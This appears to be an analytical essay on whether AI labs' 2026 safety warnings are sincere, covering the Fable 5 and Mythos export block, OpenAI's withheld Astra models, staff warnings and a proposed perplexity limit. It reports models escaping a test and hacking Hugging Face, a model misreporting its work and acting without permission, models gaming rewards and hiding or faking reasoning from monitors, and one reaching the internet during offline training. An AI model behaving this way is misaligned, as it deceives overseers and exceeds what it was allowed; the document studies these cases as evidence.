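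Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The legal basis was export control, the power to restrict what foreigners may obtain from the US. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government cited "national security authorities" but does not name a statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

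On 26 June the government let a small group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the change to additional safeguards. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic said that government researchers had tested both the new and the earlier safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". If the earlier safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear why a ban was justified.

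Yann LeCun, who had dismissed the alarm over Mythos as self-delusion, opposed the block. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, he compared it to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. He was defending access to the product of a company he had repeatedly attacked, which suggests that he objects to restrictions in general and not just to Anthropic. He also called the closed nature of American models a fundamental flaw, so he wasn't endorsing the company's approach. His start-up favours open source, so he also has a commercial interest in this position.

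### Whether officials believed Anthropic's warnings

The government ordered the block because it feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). No official seems to have cited Anthropic's warnings as the reason. Anthropic understood that a report of one method for getting around the safeguards had prompted the order. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* attributes that report to researchers at Amazon. Amazon's cloud business was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, but this evidently did not stop Amazon's researchers from finding fault with Anthropic's work.

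Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had seen the model find this way were minor and already known. It argued that eight other models could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISLE had made a similar argument about Mythos in April. In June Anthropic was itself arguing that an alarming demonstration proved little, though it could consistently say this and still hold that Mythos was exceptional.

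The warnings may still have mattered indirectly. A way around a model's safeguards is frightening only if the model is dangerous, and Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that this kind of model was. But officials could judge the model for themselves, because Urwin reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview. He also describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the department use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government may therefore have had its own reasons for the block, which is weak evidence of how far it believed Anthropic.

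If the warnings were advertising and did contribute, they were expensive. Suppose Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of the roughly $82 million a day Anthropic was earning in April. Over 18 days, that comes to about $148 million, though many customers presumably used Opus 4.8 in the meantime, which would reduce the loss. Anthropic had said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a fair process set out in law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disliked the government's case-by-case approach.

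This loss could make the April warning more credible only if Anthropic expected it, and nothing suggests that it did. It does affect how to read later warnings, because labs now know that if they call a model dangerous, officials may take it away for weeks over a single report. That gives a lab that doesn't believe its own warning more reason to keep quiet.

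## OpenAI's withheld models and the staff warnings of late 2026

When Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing in April 2026, OpenAI was already withholding GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, from the general public. It had announced the model a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kutuzov, in *Particularly dangerous*, asked whether the two announcements marked a new era or were meant to build public interest before both companies sold shares on the stock market. Either way, OpenAI gave up little, because most people who would pay for a specialised hacking model are security professionals, and OpenAI could still offer it to those it had vetted.

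Later in the year OpenAI held back products that were probably worth far more.

| Model | OpenAI's stated reason | What OpenAI withheld | Likely cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (April) | Danger of misuse | The whole model, except from vetted users | Small |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | It could attack well-protected systems by itself | Its advanced hacking abilities, except from chosen testers | A few weeks' delay, some security customers, and interruptions for other users |
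| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | It exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | The whole model | Up to seven weeks without a new top model |

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A month earlier its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI had new reason to be careful and a damaged reputation to repair.

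On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed Astra as "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties safety measures to what a model can do. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. Astra had broken out of a protected browser when the browser opened a web page. During a test on 20 recently published flaws, it also discovered two previously unknown ones and used them in an attack.

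Astra's ordinary users would get a version that refuses such work. In OpenAI's own test, this version refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers and monitoring to catch the attempts that Astra didn't refuse. At first, only a small group of testers would have the advanced abilities. Members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, would get them next.

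OpenAI had constrained itself more than Anthropic did in April, because it had published a definition of "Critical" before announcing that a model met it. But a model that meets the definition only needs stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself decided that Astra's were strong enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that summer. There were good reasons to revise it, since most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical, but a promise is worth less if the company that made it can change the terms when they begin to matter.

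The article describes OpenAI's caution as "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more careful of the two in public. Anthropic replied that its commitment to safety had not changed.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced the slowdown. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI charged the same for Astra as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A week later, OpenAI was advertising it to businesses as the best model in the world for complex work. These ordinary sales claims suggest that OpenAI did not lose much of its market because of the restriction.

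OpenAI warned that its safety checks might wrongly stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security, and it delayed some of its own training. If it had only wanted to look careful, it could have announced the limits on hacking without annoying customers who were doing other work. But both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Selling a model to almost anyone, with its most frightening ability switched off, helps with both.

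Some critics in September said OpenAI had been too relaxed. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that safety experts were worried because Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in readable words, which made it harder to tell whether the model was hiding something.

The evidence on Astra's behaviour was also mixed. OpenAI tested whether its models would cheat by giving them very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be right, since the tests differ. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident, and it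 may have fixed that specific fault more successfully than the general tendency behind it.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe (Reuters, carried by CNA as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

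Jain called the problem a trade-off. OpenAI had reduced what it calls laziness, a model's habit of giving up when a task gets hard, but a model that doesn't give up is also more likely to go around an obstacle it should respect. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

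Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. It looks like a stronger signal than the limits on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI gave up a whole product instead of one ability. OpenAI's stated reason was also less flattering, since calling a model too good at hacking is partly praise, while few customers want a model that misreports its own work.

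That last point also makes the decision weaker evidence that OpenAI cares about safety. Even a company with no interest in safety would hesitate to sell a model that ignores instructions, just as it would hesitate to sell accounting software that invents figures. Concern for either safety or product quality would have led OpenAI to the same decision, so we can't tell which one mattered. GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, by contrast, worked very well, and some customers would gladly have paid for them, so OpenAI gave up sales by limiting them. In that respect, the milder restriction is better evidence of concern about misuse, although fear of lawsuits or the government could also explain it.

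How much the shelving hurt OpenAI depends on what else it had to sell. The next day, 29 September, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol at its annual developer conference. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) reports the company's claim that Sol came close to GPT-6 Astra's performance at a fifth of the cost. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost*, relaying France 24, presents the launch as the latest move in a price war with Anthropic. OpenAI therefore had a cheap new model to announce and compete with, and it still sold GPT-6 Astra to customers who needed a more capable one.

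OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a better top model. If a new model would have added $5 million a day to OpenAI's sales (an invented figure), the delay cost the company $85 million to $235 million, minus whatever it would have lost through complaints about a model that overstepped its instructions.

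The new model was also a fifth cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The article reports that the new model did better than GPT-6 Astra on one test at less than a third of the cost. Skipping GPT-6.1 Astra was an easy decision if OpenAI's managers already knew in September that such a model was nearly ready, but otherwise they risked a competitor launching something better in the meantime.

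Labs often abandon models without telling anyone, so a critic might ask why OpenAI's head of safety explained this one to a newspaper on the eve of the company's biggest public event. OpenAI may have wanted credit for its caution, or it may have spoken up because developers would soon have asked where the model was. It could make its account more credible by publishing how all three Astra models did on the two safety evaluations in which, Jain told the Journal, GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor. Much better results for GPT-6.2 Astra on both would mean that OpenAI fixed the fault before selling the model, and anything less would mean that it lowered its standard.

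The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* had already described how both labs warned that AI was moving too fast, then launched their most powerful models and filed to go public within the same two weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra fits that pattern. According to InfoCity, it was the first model OpenAI released to the public with a "High" rating for the ability to speed up AI development itself. But the pattern alone doesn't show that the warnings are false, because a company that honestly expects its rivals to continue regardless of what it does might also warn and release at the same time.

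### What staff told reporters

Outsiders had spent seven years guessing what people inside the labs believed, but in 2026 more of those people said it publicly. In February, Axios (2026) reported that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning of growing dangers and that some had resigned. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

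Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (making models do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote publicly under his own name that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He risked little at work because he was endorsing an essay by his own chief executive.

Axios published the broadest account on 24 November. Citing more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, it reported that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. People at both companies were discussing whether to keep their best models for internal use instead of releasing them. Some wanted to stop training new ones, while others thought the problem could be solved.

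The sources described two technical problems. Labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. Labs also check for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

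Employees also told Axios that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic was prepared to delay or withhold models at its own expense. Anthropic said it had already delayed the main training of a recent model to improve security.

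OpenAI's reply doesn't address whether its executives would put profit first. Anthropic's reply comes closer to addressing this, because delaying training costs money, but it would be more convincing if the company had said how long the delay lasted.

The headline went further than the article, as headlines had with GPT-2, by describing the models as "too powerful to ever release", although some of the sources thought the faults could be fixed. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026) opens by calling the warnings "AI FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt, but gives no reason to think that the employees were lying or mistaken. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that if the models proved unsafe "we have to shut the labs down", but dismissed the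 fears as only a distraction. Nvidia sells the labs their chips, so Huang would lose a great deal if they stopped training.

### How much the testimony is worth

These employees have seen models that nobody else can test, so they are better witnesses than a professor who has read the announcement or a competitor who has not used the model. Those who spoke to a reporter without permission probably also risked their jobs.

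The employees also think that executives will play down the danger to make money, whereas critics who suspect marketing have said since 2019 that labs exaggerate it for the same reason. A company could do both, by sounding alarmed about AI in general and reassuring about the product it is currently selling. But anyone who believes the alarm is entirely a sales campaign has to explain why the people building the models want to stop selling them and, in some cases, stop building them.

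Employees who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet. If a halt to new releases would cut the share price by 20%, a researcher with $2 million of shares puts $400,000 at risk by arguing for one. The incentive is less clear for the other half of the message, that the companies have secret models far better than anything on the market. Investors might like to hear that, and a source who wanted to raise the share price could say it and add some worry to make it sound authentic. But a company can't sell a model it can't control, so this would be an odd way to raise the price.

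The number of sources is weak evidence of how common the worry is. Axios counted people "familiar with" the debates and interviewed some outside the two companies, so fewer than two dozen of them may have been employees. People who are alarmed also have more reason to call a reporter. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers, 50 might be very worried and 950 not. If half of the worried researchers and 1% of the others were willing to talk to a reporter, the reporter would hear from about 25 worried people and 10 others. About 70% of the sources would then be very worried, compared with 5% of the lab's researchers.

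The sources said that many of their colleagues agreed with them. They may be right, but people tend to talk most with colleagues who think as they do. A lab that presents itself as worried about AI also attracts worried applicants, who work together and can convince one another without new evidence. But the commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the labs began to change in June, when internal tests showed more capable and more persistent models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that he was relying on personal experience. If he is right, a shared culture can't be the whole explanation, because that culture existed before June.

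The testimony counts against deliberate deception by the labs as a whole, but less against deception by the people who run them. Employees complained that executives did not take the danger seriously enough. If they were right, an executive could announce a warning that the staff believe and the executive does not. A lab might also hold back a model because its researchers would otherwise resign or complain publicly. The company would then be acting under pressure, but from people whose concern was sincere.

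The staff's fears do not prove that the danger is real. OpenAI's staff were worried about GPT-2 as well, and the company later reported no strong evidence of misuse. Employees in 2026 had more evidence. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake identities online and to put malicious code into an open-source project. These findings independently support the claim that advanced models overstep their instructions, but no outsider has published similar tests of the unreleased models that frightened the sources most.

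Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, responded that the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees". A hearing with legal protection for witnesses would produce better evidence than anonymous interviews, because members of Congress could ask what each person had seen and call employees who were not worried. A confidential survey of everyone at both companies would be a better way than a hearing to find out how many agreed with the warnings.

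### Models that only the lab uses

By 2026 at least one lab was using a withheld model for its own work, although most arguments about withheld models have assumed that they sit unused. In August Anthropic described Model 2, a system it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, autonomous tasks and generating data. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it had never intended to sell. It did not claim to be withholding the model for safety, so this case is not evidence of either caution or pretence.

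Withholding a model is a weaker costly signal when the lab still uses it internally. The lab gives up sales, but the model can help build its successor, which may be worth more. Suppose a chip running the model could either earn $10 an hour serving customers or save the lab $9 an hour in research costs. Keeping the model private then loses the lab only $1 an hour. If the research use is worth $12 an hour, the lab gains $2 an hour by withholding the model and can still call the decision a sacrifice.

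It also gives critics another motive to attribute to labs, the desire to keep an advantage over everyone else. Jeremy Howard made a version of this charge in June, when Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with AI research while using its own best model for the same work. The charge becomes more serious if labs keep their most capable models in-house and sell outsiders only narrower products for business, science or mathematics, an idea Axios heard from some insiders.

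A withheld model can even serve as an advertisement. In November, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. He had produced the proof with an unreleased research version of Claude. Potential customers and investors could read about that version even though nobody could buy it.

Withholding a model protects the public from customers who would misuse it, which was OpenAI's concern with GPT-2 and Anthropic's with Mythos, but it gives much less protection from a model that acts on its own. OpenAI acknowledged in *Path to Astra* that a model could take unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after release. Unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot during training. According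 to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly two and a half hours.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warning that internal testing and use also carry risks. A lab that believed its unreleased model posed such risks but kept using it freely would be acting inconsistently, even if it never sold the model.

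How a lab treats its own models is therefore a better test of its sincerity than whether it sells them. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and delayed a large training run until 28 August. It also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and monitored all of the model's work, including its written reasoning. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models on tasks involving outside tools.

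These measures slowed OpenAI's own research, which customers never see, so they are easier to explain as damage control than as a way of making a product look desirable. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and even a company that cared only about lawsuits and regulators would have stopped to fix the problem. The September pause evidently did not prevent OpenAI from finishing GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the pause as brief and reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

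Outsiders have to rely on the labs for nearly all of this. They can buy GPT-6.2 Astra and test it, but they can't see how many copies of an unreleased model are running inside the company or what it is allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the company's internal use of that model. A similar account of models that never go on sale would be more useful, because no customers will be using them and finding their faults.

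### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November, within days of the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had put off its own listing until the following year and was raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Anthropic's stock market listing gives critics more reason for suspicion. The company now has shareholders who can sell as soon as growth slows, and its managers and many of its staff can see each day how a decision affects their wealth. In 2023, Andy Matuschak asked how the company would resist pressure from its funders to go faster, and that pressure has presumably increased.

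Anthropic's listing also gives new grounds for trust, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, which makes it riskier to invent a danger. Its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risks of the business, according to Tom's Hardware. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investors sue over dangers that a company left out and hardly ever over dangers that failed to appear, so lawyers advise companies to list every risk they can think of. Dario Amodei's conduct is a little more informative, because he repeated his call to slow the development of the most advanced models on the day of the listing, when most chief executives talk about growth.

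Outsiders can also use a share price to test an assumption behind the marketing charge, that alarm makes a lab more valuable. If it does, Anthropic's shares should tend to rise when the company withholds a model or its staff sound frightened. On 24 November, the day of the report about the staff warnings, the shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time. One morning's trading proves very little, because prices move for many reasons. After ten or twenty such announcements, outsiders should be able to compare the shares with those of similar companies and see whether there is a pattern.

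### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits to AI development and commit not to cross them until they can do specific things to keep models under control. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers had also used perplexity to compare copies of GPT-2. Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity figures, measured on a collection of the company's code that it had kept out of training.

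He gave them as log-perplexity, the logarithm of the usual figure. Assuming natural logarithms, as is normal in this field, it is possible to work out the typical probability that each model gave to the right next token:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
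| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown, but probably another large change |

The abilities change a great deal even though the probabilities rise slowly. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which level. He expected the usual ways of checking a model's intentions to work less well as the figure fell. A limit would give researchers time to develop better methods, such as a replacement for reading the model's written reasoning.

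Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that labs usually guard such data as trade secrets. In 2023 Pachocki's predecessor, Ilya Sutskever, said OpenAI was hiding details of GPT-4 mainly because of competition. OpenAI gave up some of what it was protecting then when it published figures for GPT-4 and much more recent models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for doing so "at a real cost to itself". He also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic had.

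OpenAI has given up nothing so far by making the proposal. Pachocki asked for a limit that all the leading developers would accept, and did not promise that OpenAI would stop alone if they refused. A lab might propose this because it wanted to slow down but feared being overtaken, or because it wanted to look responsible and expected its rivals to refuse. Hindustan Times doubts that all the developers will agree, especially Anthropic, which now has public shareholders, and the developers of open-weight models.

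The choice of measure could also favour OpenAI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose OpenAI's model splits a text into 1,300 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.76. An Anthropic model that predicts the whole text equally well but splits it into 1,700 tokens would have a log-perplexity of 0.58. Under a limit of 0.70 per token, Anthropic would have to stop while OpenAI could carry on.

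The fault is easy to correct by measuring how well a model predicts whole words or characters instead of tokens, and Pachocki himself listed the difficulty of comparing labs first among the weaknesses of his idea. Both facts count against reading the rule as an attempt to gain regulatory advantage, although it looks like one. He also admitted that perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after the main training, including the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A lab could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

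OpenAI could show it was serious about the proposal by naming a figure at which it would pause for a fixed period, whatever its competitors did. It would have to give something up even for a short pause, and outsiders could check whether it had kept its word if they were allowed to measure the models themselves.
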